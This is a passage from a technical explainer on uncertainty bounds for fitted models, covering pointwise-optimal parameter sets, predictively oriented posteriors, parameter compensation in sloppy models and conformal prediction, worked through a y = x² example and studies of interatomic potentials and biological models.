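| −0.4 + 2.2x | (2, 4) | −0.4 | 1.8 | 4 | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| *True value* | | *0* | *1* | *4* | *9* | *100* |

The range of the three predictions contains the true value everywhere between 0 and 2, not just at the three observations. Once x exceeds 2, the true value falls outside the range. At x = 3, the predictions span only 5 to 6.2, while the true value is 9.

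POPS is meant for far more data than parameters, and here we have only three points for two parameters. But more data from the same interval does not solve the problem. With unlimited observations between 0 and 2, the fits at x = 3 span 4.5 to 6.5. This range does not collapse as the Bayesian one does, but it still excludes the true value of 9. The true value still falls outside the range immediately beyond x = 2, and, as with the ensemble of lines, the range widens more slowly than the error grows.

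POPS also responds only to misfit in the training data. A parabola passes through all three observations, so every rᵢ is zero and POPS predicts exactly 9 at x = 3 with no uncertainty. It would make the same prediction if the true function also contained a term c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), which is zero at all three observations. If we withhold the observation at x = 2, the line y = x fits the other two perfectly, and POPS predicts 2 at x = 2 with no uncertainty, although the true value is 4.

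### A box around the fits

The highest and lowest predictions among the pointwise fits can serve directly as bounds. But Swinburne and Perez found that these fits cluster too closely around the least-squares solution to represent the typical size of the error. Storing one fit for every training point also takes a lot of memory when the training set is large. They therefore draw a box around all the fits and treat every parameter setting inside it as equally likely.

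The simplest box takes the range of each coefficient separately. In the running dataset, the intercept runs from −1 to 0 and the slope from 1.8 to 2.2, which allows predictions from 4.4 to 6.6 at x = 3. Swinburne and Perez instead use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the fits vary, and align the box with those directions. This narrows the range to about 4.9 to 6.4, but none of these ranges contains 9.

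The box takes little time to compute. In a test with 10,000 training points and between 10 and 1,000 parameters, fitting took about twice as long as Bayesian ridge regression, a standard method whose prior favours small parameters. Predictions took practically the same time with both methods.

When a model has many parameters, bounds computed from a random sample of models in the box are much narrower than bounds computed from the whole box. The most extreme predictions are at the corners, and random samples rarely come near them. If 1,596 axes of the box all contributed equally to a prediction, the most extreme of 500 sampled models would typically reach only about 4 percent of the way from the centre's prediction to a corner's. The narrower bounds are more useful but less conservative.

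In *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, Kermode (2026) found further practical difficulties when applying POPS to silicon potentials. The formula divides by leverage, so a point with almost no influence on the fit can require an enormous correction. When Kermode built the box from every training row, a few such points made it so large that the energy of an ordinary silicon crystal varied by 2 × 10¹² millielectronvolts per atom. The standard software avoids this by discarding the rows whose leverage is below the median, but the box is then guaranteed to cover only the remaining rows.

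The width also depends on the ridge, a small constant that stabilises the matrix inverse. For one potential, raising the ridge from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻² of the largest eigenvalue increased the spread in the crystal's energy from 4.5 to 263 millielectronvolts per atom. The choice of coordinates also affects the width. Writing the same three lines of the running dataset as a + b(x − 1) instead of a + bx changes the simple box at x = 3 from [4.4, 6.6] to [4.6, 6.2].

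### Tests on held-out points

Swinburne and Perez first fitted a parabola to 100 points on a sine curve. The Bayesian interval missed much of the curve even at three standard deviations, while the pointwise fits and the box contained it.

The main test used an interatomic potential for tungsten with 1,596 parameters. It was trained on random subsets of energies and forces from 10,000 deliberately varied arrangements of 2 to 32 atoms, and the bounds were checked on 10,000 held-out values. With 0.06 training values per parameter, 2 percent of the held-out values fell outside the envelope. With 33 per parameter, 0.2 percent did. The mean absolute error predicted from models sampled in the box was only 23 percent too high, so the low violation rates were not simply due to very wide bounds. Analyzing the largest dataset took about 20 minutes on one processor core.

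POPS also worked well for two other models. The first was a 120-parameter potential for an alloy of niobium, molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten, though POPS slightly underestimated how common the largest errors were. The second predicts the formation energies of about 50,000 small organic molecules by counting fragments of their structure. As with tungsten, violations became rarer as the training set grew.

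In their 2025 follow-up, Perez and colleagues sampled 500 tungsten models from the box and used the models' highest and lowest predictions as bounds. On held-out data, 2.1 percent of 3,000 energies and 3.3 percent of 53,493 force components fell outside the bounds. The bounds also widened for individual cases with unusually large errors, so they reflected more than the average error.

The same team adapted the method to MACE-MPA-0, a large pretrained neural network that predicts energies for most chemical elements. They left the network unchanged and added a linear correction based on 256 features that the network computes for each atom. They applied POPS to this correction, which they fitted to half of a large materials dataset. About 1 percent of the energies in the other half fell outside the bounds.

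All these tests drew the held-out points from the same datasets as the training points. Low violation rates are to be expected in that situation, just as a new draw from a distribution seldom falls outside the range of 1,000 earlier draws. This reasoning doesn't apply to a draw from a different distribution. The MACE-MPA-0 test is milder still, because the network's original training data included the dataset that Perez and colleagues split in half. The held-out energies were new to the correction but not to the network. (Perez and colleagues also tested material properties that were not in the training data, which the next section covers.)

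Kermode tested two silicon potentials, with 223 and 5,476 parameters, using regions meant to contain 90 percent of the errors in the forces on atoms. Kermode first measured coverage, the share of errors that fell inside these regions, on held-out configurations from the same dataset. For a harder test, Kermode refitted both potentials to data without cracks or screw dislocations (a type of crystal defect) and measured coverage on 6,056 atoms from the excluded configurations.

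The comparison method was a jackknife, which measures how much the fit changes when one training configuration is left out. Its scale was set using errors on held-out data.

| Method | Potential | Same kinds of configuration | Cracks and dislocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPS | 223 parameters | 95% | 89% |
| POPS | 5,476 parameters | 84% | 59% |
| Jackknife | 223 parameters | 79% | 76% |
| Jackknife | 5,476 parameters | 88% | 91% |

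For the larger potential, which has the lower average error, POPS covered only 50 and 40 percent of the atoms in the two types of crack, and 77 percent of those in the dislocations. Neither method was better for both potentials, and the jackknife had an advantage in the first test because its scale was fitted to the same configurations. These results are not directly comparable with the violation rates above, because Kermode treated the box as a normal distribution and tested a 90 percent region, whereas the earlier tests used the highest and lowest predictions.

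The jackknife and POPS use nearly the same formula. When each configuration is a single data point, the jackknife divides the error by 1 − hᵢ, where POPS divides it by hᵢ. In the running dataset, the jackknife therefore gives three lines, each fitted with one point left out, which predict 3, 6 and 7 at x = 3. With more data, leaving out one point hardly moves the fit, so the jackknife's range shrinks towards zero, unlike the POPS range, and needs rescaling.

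### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, tackle the same overconfidence with a method that also suits noisy data. They choose the distribution over parameters that gives the best averaged prediction. Let Q be such a distribution, P_Q the prediction averaged over it, and S(P_Q, yᵢ) a penalty for that prediction when the output is yᵢ. With prior Π and n observations, the predictively oriented posterior is the Q that minimises

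(λ/n)·Σ S(P_Q, yᵢ) + KL(Q‖Π).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from the prior, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The ordinary posterior solves almost the same problem, but it uses the average of the individual settings' penalties instead of the penalty of their averaged prediction. In the example where the output is −1 or +1, the new posterior divides its weight between the two values instead of concentrating on 0. If a single setting describes the data, both posteriors concentrate on it.

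McLatchie and colleagues prove that the averaged prediction converges to the true distribution of the data if some mixture of parameter settings reproduces that distribution. With the logarithmic penalty, the share of new outputs that fall within a 90 percent prediction region then approaches 90 percent as the amount of data grows. If no mixture reproduces the true distribution, the method converges to the best available mixture. This mixture can predict better than any single setting, but its intervals may not have the stated coverage.

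One test used a regression model with 21 parameters to predict the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness at different wavelengths. A few objects had very high redshifts, and the ordinary Bayesian intervals meant to cover more than 90 percent of cases were overconfident. The predictively oriented intervals had much better coverage. Because this was a cross-validation test within one survey, it does not show how the method would perform on a different population of objects.

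The new posterior can also show how a model is wrong. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a simple curve to 5,988 golf putts, predicting success from distance. The ordinary posterior was concentrated around one value for the effect of distance, but the new one had two peaks, which might reflect two groups of golfers. A user who saw only the ordinary posterior would have no reason to look for such groups.

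The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the running dataset, because a mixture of different lines gives several possible values at most inputs, while the true function has only one. If we assume almost no noise and a prior with little influence, the best mixture gives a third of the weight to each line that passes through two of the observations, so every observation lies on two of the three lines. The jackknife produces the same three lines. Their range at x = 3 is wider than that of the pointwise fits but still excludes 9.

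### Choosing between the methods

Perez and colleagues recommend POPS when the data are nearly noise-free, no single parameter setting fits them all, and there are many more data points than parameters. Interatomic potentials often meet these conditions, and *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026) uses POPS in molecular simulations because ordinary parameter uncertainty vanishes on such data. The model should also be linear in its parameters. For other models, the rank-one formula does not apply, and finding the best fit through each point is a separate optimisation problem.

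Noise makes the POPS range wider than necessary. If the true relationship is a straight line and the measurements scatter around it, POPS still requires a fit through each measurement, so it treats the scatter as misspecification. The range then stays wide however much data we collect. Predictively oriented posteriors are a better choice here, particularly if different parameter settings suit different parts of the data. But they are practical only for fairly small models, because the algorithm moves a group of interacting parameter settings step by step towards the solution, which takes a lot of computation and careful tuning. The theory also assumes independent observations, although the method did well in one test on house prices in neighbouring districts of Boston.

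Both methods still need an assumption about the truth beyond the data. Swinburne and Perez state that POPS assumes the model is not extrapolating strongly. In their experience, POPS usually overestimates the error where training data are sparse, but it can also severely underestimate the error, as it does on the running dataset. They recommend checking each new input with a separate measure of extrapolation. The D-optimality grade, for example, would have flagged the straight line's prediction at x = 3.

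## When errors in the parameters offset one another

A bound based on parameter uncertainty can be too narrow, but it can also be far too wide. If the errors in different parameters offset one another, the prediction is more accurate than the parameters are. This effect, called parameter compensation, can justify a tighter bound, but it often weakens or even reverses away from the training data.

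### Adding the errors or letting them cancel

Let δᵢ be the error in parameter i, and let gᵢ be the prediction's sensitivity to that parameter, or how much the prediction changes when the parameter rises by one unit. In a linear model, the parameter errors change the prediction by exactly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … . In other models, this sum is a good approximation if the errors are small.

Suppose we know the standard error dᵢ of each parameter. The cautious calculation lets every parameter err by that much at once, each in the worst direction for the prediction. This gives the separate-error bound,

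Σ |gᵢ|dᵢ.

The actual standard error of the prediction also depends on how the parameter errors are correlated:

√(gᵀCg) = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢgⱼCᵢⱼ).

The covariance matrix C has the squares dᵢ² on its diagonal. Its other entries are dᵢdⱼ times the correlation between the two errors. Since no correlation is larger than 1 in size, the second formula never gives more than the first. It gives much less when the terms off the diagonal are large and negative. (Both formulas describe one standard error, so an interval meant to hold 95 percent of the time needs about twice as much.)

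### A line fitted at x = 9, 10 and 11

Suppose we fit a straight line to observations at x = 9, 10 and 11, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The standard errors are 7.09 for the intercept and 0.71 for the slope. The two estimates have a correlation of −0.997 because the data fix the line's height near x = 10 but leave its slope uncertain. If the estimated slope is too high by 0.7, a line with the right height at x = 10 has an intercept that is 7 too low.

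The prediction at x changes by 1 for each unit change in the intercept and by x for each unit change in the slope. The table compares the two formulas with a common shortcut that treats the parameter errors as independent.

| x | Separate-error bound | Treated as independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 14.2 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 10.0 | 0.58 |
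| 12 | 15.6 | 11.1 | 1.53 |
| 20 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 77.8 | 71.1 | 63.6 |

At x = 10 the separate-error bound is 25 times the actual standard error. The factor falls to 10 at x = 12, to 3 at x = 20 and to 1.2 at x = 100. At x = 0 the slope has no effect on the prediction, so nothing can offset the error in the intercept. At x = −10 the sensitivity to the slope is negative, so a slope that is too steep and an intercept that is too low both lower the prediction.

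The shortcut is unsafe because it leaves out how the two parameter errors reinforce each other at x = −10, so its error bound is too narrow there. At x = 10, the bound is 17 times too wide.

The separate-error bound also depends on how the modeller writes the formula. If we write the same line as a + b(x − 10), the errors in a and b are uncorrelated, and the bound at x = 12 drops from 15.6 to 2.0. The actual standard error is 1.53 either way, so much of the width in the first version came from measuring the intercept ten units away from the data. When the errors are uncorrelated, the separate-error bound is at most the actual standard error times the square root of the number of parameters, which is 1.41 for a line.

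The same is true of worst-case bounds. If each of the three observations may be off by up to 1, the fitted line's error is at most 1 at x = 10 and 2.33 at x = 12. Bounding the errors in the intercept and slope separately gives 20.3 and 22.3 at those points. At x = −10, both methods give 20.3.

Coefficient errors can also offset one another in the running dataset. When each observation may be off by up to 0.1, the parabola through all three is off by at most 0.7 at x = 3. Its constant, linear and quadratic coefficients may be off by up to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, so adding their separate effects gives a bound of 0.1 + 3 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.2 = 3.1. At x = −1 both calculations give 0.7, because the coefficient errors can all shift the prediction in the same direction there.

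### Sloppy models

Many scientific models have dozens of parameters, and large changes in some combinations of them barely affect the fit. Modellers find these combinations with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's outputs at the training inputs change with the parameters. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and the larger its eigenvalue λ, the better the data determine that combination. The standard error of the combination is 1/√λ.

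In a sloppy model, the eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly over many orders of magnitude. According to *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide to fitting models in systems biology, a few "stiff" combinations of parameters determine how the model behaves, and the data leave the remaining "sloppy" combinations practically unknown.

The line fitted near x = 10 is a small example, with eigenvalues of about 305 and 0.02. The stiff combination is almost exactly proportional to the line's height at x = 10. The sloppy combination raises the intercept by about 10 for every unit it lowers the slope, which leaves that height unchanged.

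We can rewrite the variance of any prediction as a sum over these combinations:

gᵀCg = Σₖ (g·vₖ)²/λₖ.

A tiny λₖ makes its term very large unless g·vₖ, the prediction's sensitivity to that combination of parameters, is also tiny. This sensitivity is always tiny at the training inputs, because a combination that strongly affected the outputs there would have a large eigenvalue. A new prediction can therefore be accurate even when the parameters are poorly known, but only if it depends on the same well-determined combinations as the data.

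*Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* (2026) describes a case where errors in the parameters offset one another. The data left two of the model's parameters very uncertain but determined their ratio well. The typical size of a collaboration depends on that ratio, so it could be estimated precisely even though neither parameter could.

A power-station generator shows how the condition can fail. Kumar, Parimi and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy*, analysed a standard model with eleven parameters. After a disturbance, the rotor swings about 2.5 times a second and settles within roughly a second, while slower magnetic changes continue. In a record from 3 to 5 seconds after the disturbance, the eigenvalues spanned eleven orders of magnitude, and the rotor's inertia was one of the two parameters determined least precisely.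 In a record of the first two seconds, inertia was the parameter determined most precisely, with a standard error of 0.1 percent.

By the third second, the swing had shrunk to about three millionths of its original size. The main effect it left was a small shift in the slower changes, which other parameters could reproduce almost perfectly. Starting with a larger swing or changing the load did not make it possible to determine inertia from the late record. A model fitted only to late records could therefore have a badly wrong inertia and still predict other late records well. Other parameters would not offset that error when the model predicted the first swing after the next disturbance.

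A model can fit its data even when some of its parameters have the wrong sign. *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting* (2025) found that different parameter sets in a model of interacting species could reproduce the same population history, and that some plausible sets had interactions with the wrong sign. Such a model might predict the next few years of an undisturbed ecosystem well. But if someone removes a species, the effect on the others depends on whether it was helping or harming them, so the model could get even the direction of the change wrong.

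Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, call sloppiness "a friend of prediction" but warn that a good fit is weak evidence about the mechanism. They compare two models of the cell cycle in frog embryos. The detailed one has 13 free parameters, and many combinations of protein production and breakdown rates give it the right period of about 40 minutes because its internal parameters can compensate. The simpler one replaces part of the mechanism with a directly measured response and has three free parameters, and far fewer combinations of the two rates give it the right period. An independent measurement can thus limit how much the parameters can compensate for one another, which makes the remaining parameters more trustworthy under new conditions.

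### Cancellation in differences

Errors can also offset each other between two predictions. If predictions A and B have errors of equal standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the error of their difference has a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

If predictions A and B each have an error with standard deviation σ, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41σ when the two errors are independent, but only 0.14σ when their correlation is 0.99. In a linear model, the difference has sensitivity g_A − g_B to the parameters, where g_A and g_B are the sensitivities of the two predictions. Any feature with the same value in A and B therefore cancels, along with the error in its parameter.

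The line fitted near x = 10 gives predictions with standard errors of 63.6 at x = 100 and 64.3 at x = 101. The difference between the two predictions is the slope, whose standard error is 0.71. Treating the two errors as independent would give the difference a standard error of 90.5.

Materials scientists depend on this kind of cancellation. The energy needed to create a crystal defect is the difference between the energies of two nearly identical arrangements of atoms, one with the defect and one without. Swinburne and Perez point out that estimating an error for each arrangement separately will usually greatly overstate the error of the defect energy. They express uncertainty through the parameters partly for this reason, so that the same parameter error affects both arrangements.

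Errors cancel less if the model has the wrong form. The least-squares line for the running dataset is off by 80.3 at x = 10 and by 99.3 at x = 11. These errors partly cancel in the difference between the two predictions, which is off by 19. But the true difference is 21 and the line predicts 2, so the relative error in the difference is 90 percent, compared with 80 percent for the prediction at x = 10. If someone measures the true value of 100 at x = 10, adding the predicted difference gives 102 at x = 11. This reduces the error there from 99.3 to 19, but the prediction is still far from accurate.

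### Property tests on tungsten

Perez and colleagues tested their tungsten potential on material properties that were not in its training data. They ran each calculation with 500 parameter settings sampled from the box of pointwise fits, finding the lowest-energy structure separately for each setting. They then divided the actual error of the best-fit potential by the standard deviation of the 500 results. The table gives the mean of this ratio for each property.

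| Property | Cases | Mean ratio of actual error to predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Energies of other crystal structures relative to tungsten's usual one (bcc) | 12 | 1.21 |
| Volumes relative to bcc | 12 | 0.52 |
| Bulk moduli (resistance to compression) | 13 | 0.89 |
| Interstitial defects (an extra atom squeezed into the crystal) | 5 | 0.99 |
| Surfaces | 11 | 0.24 |

In every case, the range of the 500 results contained the value from the quantum-mechanical calculation. The standard deviations matched the actual errors less consistently. Perez and colleagues treat a ratio of absolute error to predicted standard deviation near 1 as a good match, but normally distributed errors with the predicted standard deviation would have a mean ratio of 0.80. Relative to 0.80, the potential's errors were about 50 percent larger than predicted for crystal energies and about 70 percent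 smaller at surfaces.

Perez and colleagues note that the method overestimated the errors by a factor of about two for volumes and four for surfaces. They call the surface result conservative but do not explain either overestimate. Parameter errors that offset one another could account for both, but the tests do not show that they did.

Ordinary cancellation cannot be the whole explanation, because the predicted standard deviation already includes it. A surface energy is the difference between the energies of a crystal with a surface and one without, and each of the 500 settings was used to calculate both. The actual errors would therefore have to offset one another more completely than they do in the sampled settings. This is possible because the box contains combinations of parameters that none of the pointwise fits has, which is why Swinburne and Perez describe its error estimates as conservative.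 However, the same box gave standard deviations that were too small for crystal energies, so its shape alone does not explain why the results for surfaces were so different.

The small errors could also be due to chance. The eleven surface energies had the same order in nearly all the sampled settings, although their values varied widely, which suggests that they rise and fall together from one setting to the next. If so, they provide little more than one independent test, and a normally distributed error is smaller than 0.24 standard deviations about one time in five. Recalculating the surface energies with the pointwise fits would help separate these explanations. If the spread shrank to the size of the actual errors, the box had lost some of the compensation between parameter errors. Liu and colleagues note that surface energies remain particularly hard for large pretrained potentials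 to predict, so the small errors for tungsten may not carry over to other models.

Errors largely cancelled in one group of structures but not in another. Three of the crystal structures, C14, C15 and C36, are different stackings of the same layers of atoms. The potential underestimated the energy of all three relative to bcc by similar amounts, so the errors in the energy differences between them were at most a quarter as large. The five interstitial defects are also closely related, but the potential overestimated three of their energies and underestimated the other two. The error in the energy difference between two of them, labelled 111 and 100, was 1.7 times the larger of their individual errors, and the potential ranked the defects in the wrong order. Similarity between two structures is therefore a reason to check for shared error, but doesn't guarantee it.

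Perez and colleagues suggest a cause for one other gap. The potential overestimated the crystal's higher vibration frequencies, and the 500 results for those frequencies covered a very broad range. These frequencies depend on the curvature of the energy, but the training data contained only energies and their slopes, the forces. The prediction may therefore have depended on combinations of parameters that the data did not determine well.

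A bound that is too wide is also of little use. The rate at which an atom hops into a neighbouring gap in the crystal depends exponentially on an energy barrier, which is again a difference between two energies. The potential overestimated this barrier by about 0.5 electronvolts, and the sampled settings gave a reasonable estimate of that error. At 1,000 kelvin, an error of this size changes the hopping rate by a factor of about 330. If a bound on the barrier ignored cancellation and came out several times wider, it would allow almost any rate.

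### When parameters absorb a mistake in the model

The formula √(gᵀCg) assumes that some setting of the parameters makes the model correct. If none does, fitting can shift the parameters to compensate for the model's error. The fit then looks good, but the shift is right only for the conditions in the training data.

Suppose we fit the line at x = 9, 10 and 11 to exact values of y = x². The fitted line, −99.3 + 20x, is within 0.67 of all three values because its slope and intercept together approximate the curve near x = 10. At x = 0 the line is off by 99.3, about 14 times the standard error calculated for noise of standard deviation 1. The separate-error bound equals the standard error there, so it is no safer.

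A model of growing cells shows how a parameter with a physical meaning can do the same. Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, generated data from the growth law

du/dt = ru(1 − (u/K)²),

where u is the density of cells, K its maximum and r the growth rate at low density. They then fitted the more common logistic law, which has u/K in place of (u/K)². The fits were excellent and the estimates of r were precise, but the estimates depended strongly on how many cells the experiment started with. A researcher comparing two such experiments would wrongly conclude that the cells were different.

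The two laws give the same growth at density u only if the logistic r equals the true r multiplied by (1 + u/K). An r fitted to cells at 80 percent of the maximum density is therefore 80 percent too high for a sparse population, and its standard error does not reflect this bias.

According to *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, even a very flexible neural network can be misspecified if it leaves out some of the physics or the data cover too few conditions.

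### Accurate peaks and overconfident intervals in a blood-clotting model

In *ParetoEnsembles.jl*, Varner (2026) tested compensation between parameter errors with both a correct model and a wrong one. The model tracks 34 substances involved in blood clotting and has 42 rate constants. Varner used it to simulate the production of thrombin, the enzyme that forms clots, at three concentrations of tissue factor, the protein that starts clotting. Varner then added 15 percent noise, re-estimated ten of the rate constants from the noisy data, and kept 222 parameter sets that fitted about equally well.

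In the first test, the other 32 constants were correct, but one of the ten estimates was still off by a factor of five and another by more than a factor of two. Yet the average prediction came within 7 percent of the true peak in thrombin at three new concentrations, because the errors in the estimates offset one another. For example, parameter sets with a faster enzyme early in the process tended to have a slower one later, with a correlation of −0.81.

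Over five repetitions with new noise, intervals meant to cover 95 percent of the thrombin curve covered 87 to 90 percent of its time points. They always contained the true time of the peak but contained its true height in only two of the five repetitions. Varner suggests that the search may have explored too little of the sloppy directions, along which the fit barely changes but the predictions do. Even with the right model, the intervals could be unreliable when the parameter errors offset one another well in the point prediction.

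For the second test, Varner changed six of the constants by 30 percent before generating the data, then fitted the model with those six at their original values, so no values of the ten adjustable constants could reproduce the data exactly. The ten estimates compensated for much of the error, and the predictions still followed the training data closely. At the new concentrations, the predicted peaks were within 4 to 6 percent of the true values, about as accurate as before, but the 95 percent intervals covered only 31 to 48 percent of the time points.

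The intervals failed because every parameter set contained the same six wrong constants, just as every member of the earlier ensemble was a straight line. The mistake also changed which predictions were accurate. With the correct constants, the intervals had contained the true delay before clotting starts, but the predicted total amount of thrombin was too high. With the wrong constants, the predicted delay was 5 to 9 percent too long, and the predicted total was within 2.5 percent of the truth. So an accurate prediction of one quantity was no evidence that errors in the parameters would offset one another for a different quantity.

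Two of the new concentrations lay between those in the training data and the third was only slightly higher, so this was a mild test of extrapolation. Varner also simulated haemophilia by reducing one clotting factor to 30 percent and then 5 percent of its normal level. The true curves stayed within the intervals, so the parameter errors still offset one another after a substantial change, but that simulation used the correct constants.

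### Tightening a bound without relying on luck

A modeller who wants to benefit from offsetting errors has to keep the correlations between the parameters, because a table of individual standard errors allows only the separate-error bound. Rounding the parameters one at a time can also make predictions less accurate. In the line fitted near x = 10, changing the slope by 0.05 without adjusting the intercept moves the prediction at x = 10 by 0.5, nearly a full standard error.

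The safest way to keep the correlations is to store whole parameter sets and carry each one through the entire calculation. When the result is a difference, both terms should be calculated with the same set. Repeating a long simulation hundreds of times can be too slow, so Swinburne and Perez list two alternatives: reweighting the results of existing simulations, and calculating how the final result responds to small changes in the parameters. Perez and colleagues tried the second alternative on a tungsten volume ratio and the hopping barrier. They calculated the sensitivities once and used them to estimate the results for the sampled parameter sets. The estimates were within 4 percent of the full calculations.

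The next step is to divide √(gᵀCg) by Σ|gᵢ|dᵢ at the new input. A ratio near 1 means that the errors offset one another very little, so the tighter formula gives almost the same bound as the looser one. A very small ratio means that the tighter bound depends on large errors cancelling almost exactly, and therefore on an accurate covariance matrix. For the line, the ratio at x = 10 is 0.04. If the correlation were −0.98 instead of −0.997, the standard error there would rise from 0.58 to 1.4.

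It also helps to check which combinations of parameters the new prediction depends on. If most of the variance in the sum over eigenvectors comes from sloppy combinations, more data of the same kind may do little to reduce it, as with the generator's late records. A different kind of measurement, such as a record of the first two seconds, can reduce it much more.

None of these steps detects a wrong model, so the last test is to change something that the fit holds fixed. The modeller can vary the constants taken from the literature within their uncertainty, or add a plausible extra term, and refit the model each time. If the predictions at the new input stay close together, the shifts in the fitted parameters still offset one another there, at least for the changes tried. If the predictions spread apart, the bound should cover all of them. For example, adding a quadratic term to the line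 fitted to y = x² at 9, 10 and 11 changes the fit at those points by at most 0.67 but moves the prediction at x = 0 by 99.3. In such a case, adding the parameter errors separately is not safe either, and the modeller needs a direct assumption about the true function or a measurement near the new input.

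## Calibrating a bound and testing it beyond the data

Nearly every bound described so far contains a number that the modeller has to choose, such as a Lipschitz constant or a multiple of an ensemble's spread. Calibration sets this number from the model's errors on cases not used to fit it. The best-known method, conformal prediction, guarantees a stated coverage without any assumption about the true function, but only for new cases that resemble the calibration cases, so a calibrated bound still needs a separate test beyond the data.

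### Split conformal prediction

The usual version takes four steps.

1. Divide the data at random into a training part and a calibration part with n cases.
2. Fit the model to the training part only.
3. Calculate the absolute error on each calibration case and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a coverage of 1 − α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to get a position k. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus the k-th smallest error.

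Suppose the model is the least-squares line −1/3 + 2x and we have nine more observations of y = x² at random inputs between 0 and 2.

| Input | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the line | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

For 80 percent coverage, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so every interval extends 0.63 on either side of the line.

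The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the nine old cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when we rank all ten errors from smallest to largest. It takes one of the first eight places with probability 8/10, and in that case it is no larger than the eighth calibration error. This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so a bad model gets wide intervals but the same coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) also gives an upper limit on the coverage of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two errors are equal.

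The stated probability is an average over calibration sets and new inputs, so the true coverage for a particular calibration set can fall below it. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, give the distribution of true coverage across calibration sets. With a target of 80 percent, the standard deviation of true coverage is 12 percentage points for nine calibration cases and 1.3 percentage points for 999.

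Like other high-probability bounds, the interval can also fail every time in one region. In the example, it contains the truth for exactly 80 percent of the inputs between 0 and 2, but it misses at every input between 0.8 and 1.2. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives from classical statistics that a method valid for every distribution can't also guarantee coverage at each input, unless its intervals are trivially wide. This guarantee becomes possible if we assume a formula, such as a straight line with normal noise.

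At x = 3 the interval runs from 5.04 to 6.29, but the true value is 9. The interval excludes the true value at every input beyond about 2.14. An input of 3 could never have been among the calibration cases, so the old and new cases are not exchangeable and the guarantee does not apply.

Exchangeability can also fail without extrapolation. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* gives an example with simulated aircraft engines, each of which supplies many rows of data. When the calibration rows came from engines also used in training, the calibration errors were too small, and intervals meant to cover 95 percent of cases covered 90 percent on new engines. Calibrating on engines kept entirely out of training raised coverage to 96 percent.

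The same benchmark compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The conformal intervals covered at least 94.6 percent of random test cases on every dataset. Five of the datasets also had test cases that required true extrapolation, such as concrete older than any in the training data or ship speeds above the training range. The 11 methods that always gave an interval covered 46 percent of these cases on average.

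### Reweighting for a known change of inputs

If the new inputs come from a different distribution but the relationship between input and output is unchanged, weights can restore the guarantee. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probability densities of input x in the calibration data and in use, and let w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Tibshirani and colleagues give each calibration error the share

w(xᵢ)/(Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)),

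where x is the new input and the sum runs over the calibration cases. The new case's own share is w(x) divided by the same total. Its error is unknown, so the method counts that error as infinite. The interval extends to the smallest error at which the shares add up to 1 − α.

Suppose three quarters of the new inputs fall between 0.5 and 1.5, where the line fits worst, but only half of the calibration inputs do. The weights are 1.5 in that range and 0.5 outside it. The unweighted interval covers only 70 percent of new cases. With the weights, its half-width for inputs in that range rises from 0.63 to 0.66, and coverage rises to 85 percent.

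Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2 percent of cases in a random test set, but only 82.2 percent after the team resampled the test set to favour certain inputs. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8 percent, but coverage varied more from trial to trial because weighting lowers the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the example with the line, the nine calibration cases have an effective sample size of about 7.4.

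The method fails where the calibration data have no mass. At x = 3, p(x) is zero and the ratio q(x)/p(x) has no finite value. As the weight of the new case grows, its share of the total weight approaches 1. According to *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), the interval becomes infinite exactly when the calibration shares add up to less than 1 − α. For 80 percent coverage, this happens once the new case weighs more than a quarter as much as all the calibration cases together. The coverage guarantee still holds because an infinite interval contains the true value, but the interval is useless.

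In practice, modellers have to estimate the weights, for example with a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones. The weighted method in the engineering benchmark returned infinite intervals for 98 percent of the cases that needed extrapolation. This is the right response, but for old concrete the method gave finite intervals in 3 percent of cases, and those intervals contained the true strength only 67 percent of the time.

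*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) keeps the weights stable by capping them, and can also drop new cases that have no similar calibration cases. In tests on molecules, it more than halved the gap between stated and actual coverage compared with earlier methods. However, the dropped cases get no guarantee, and the user has to set a minimum share of cases to keep, which can mean keeping some cases without similar calibration cases.

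Weights based on inputs can't correct for a change in the relationship between inputs and output. One dataset in the benchmark came from a roadside sensor that estimates carbon monoxide. Models trained on its data from before December were tested through the winter. Nearly all the winter inputs were within the training range, but cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor responded. The coverage of a Gaussian process fell from at least 93 percent in earlier months to between 69 and 74 percent from December to March.

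### Very high confidence levels

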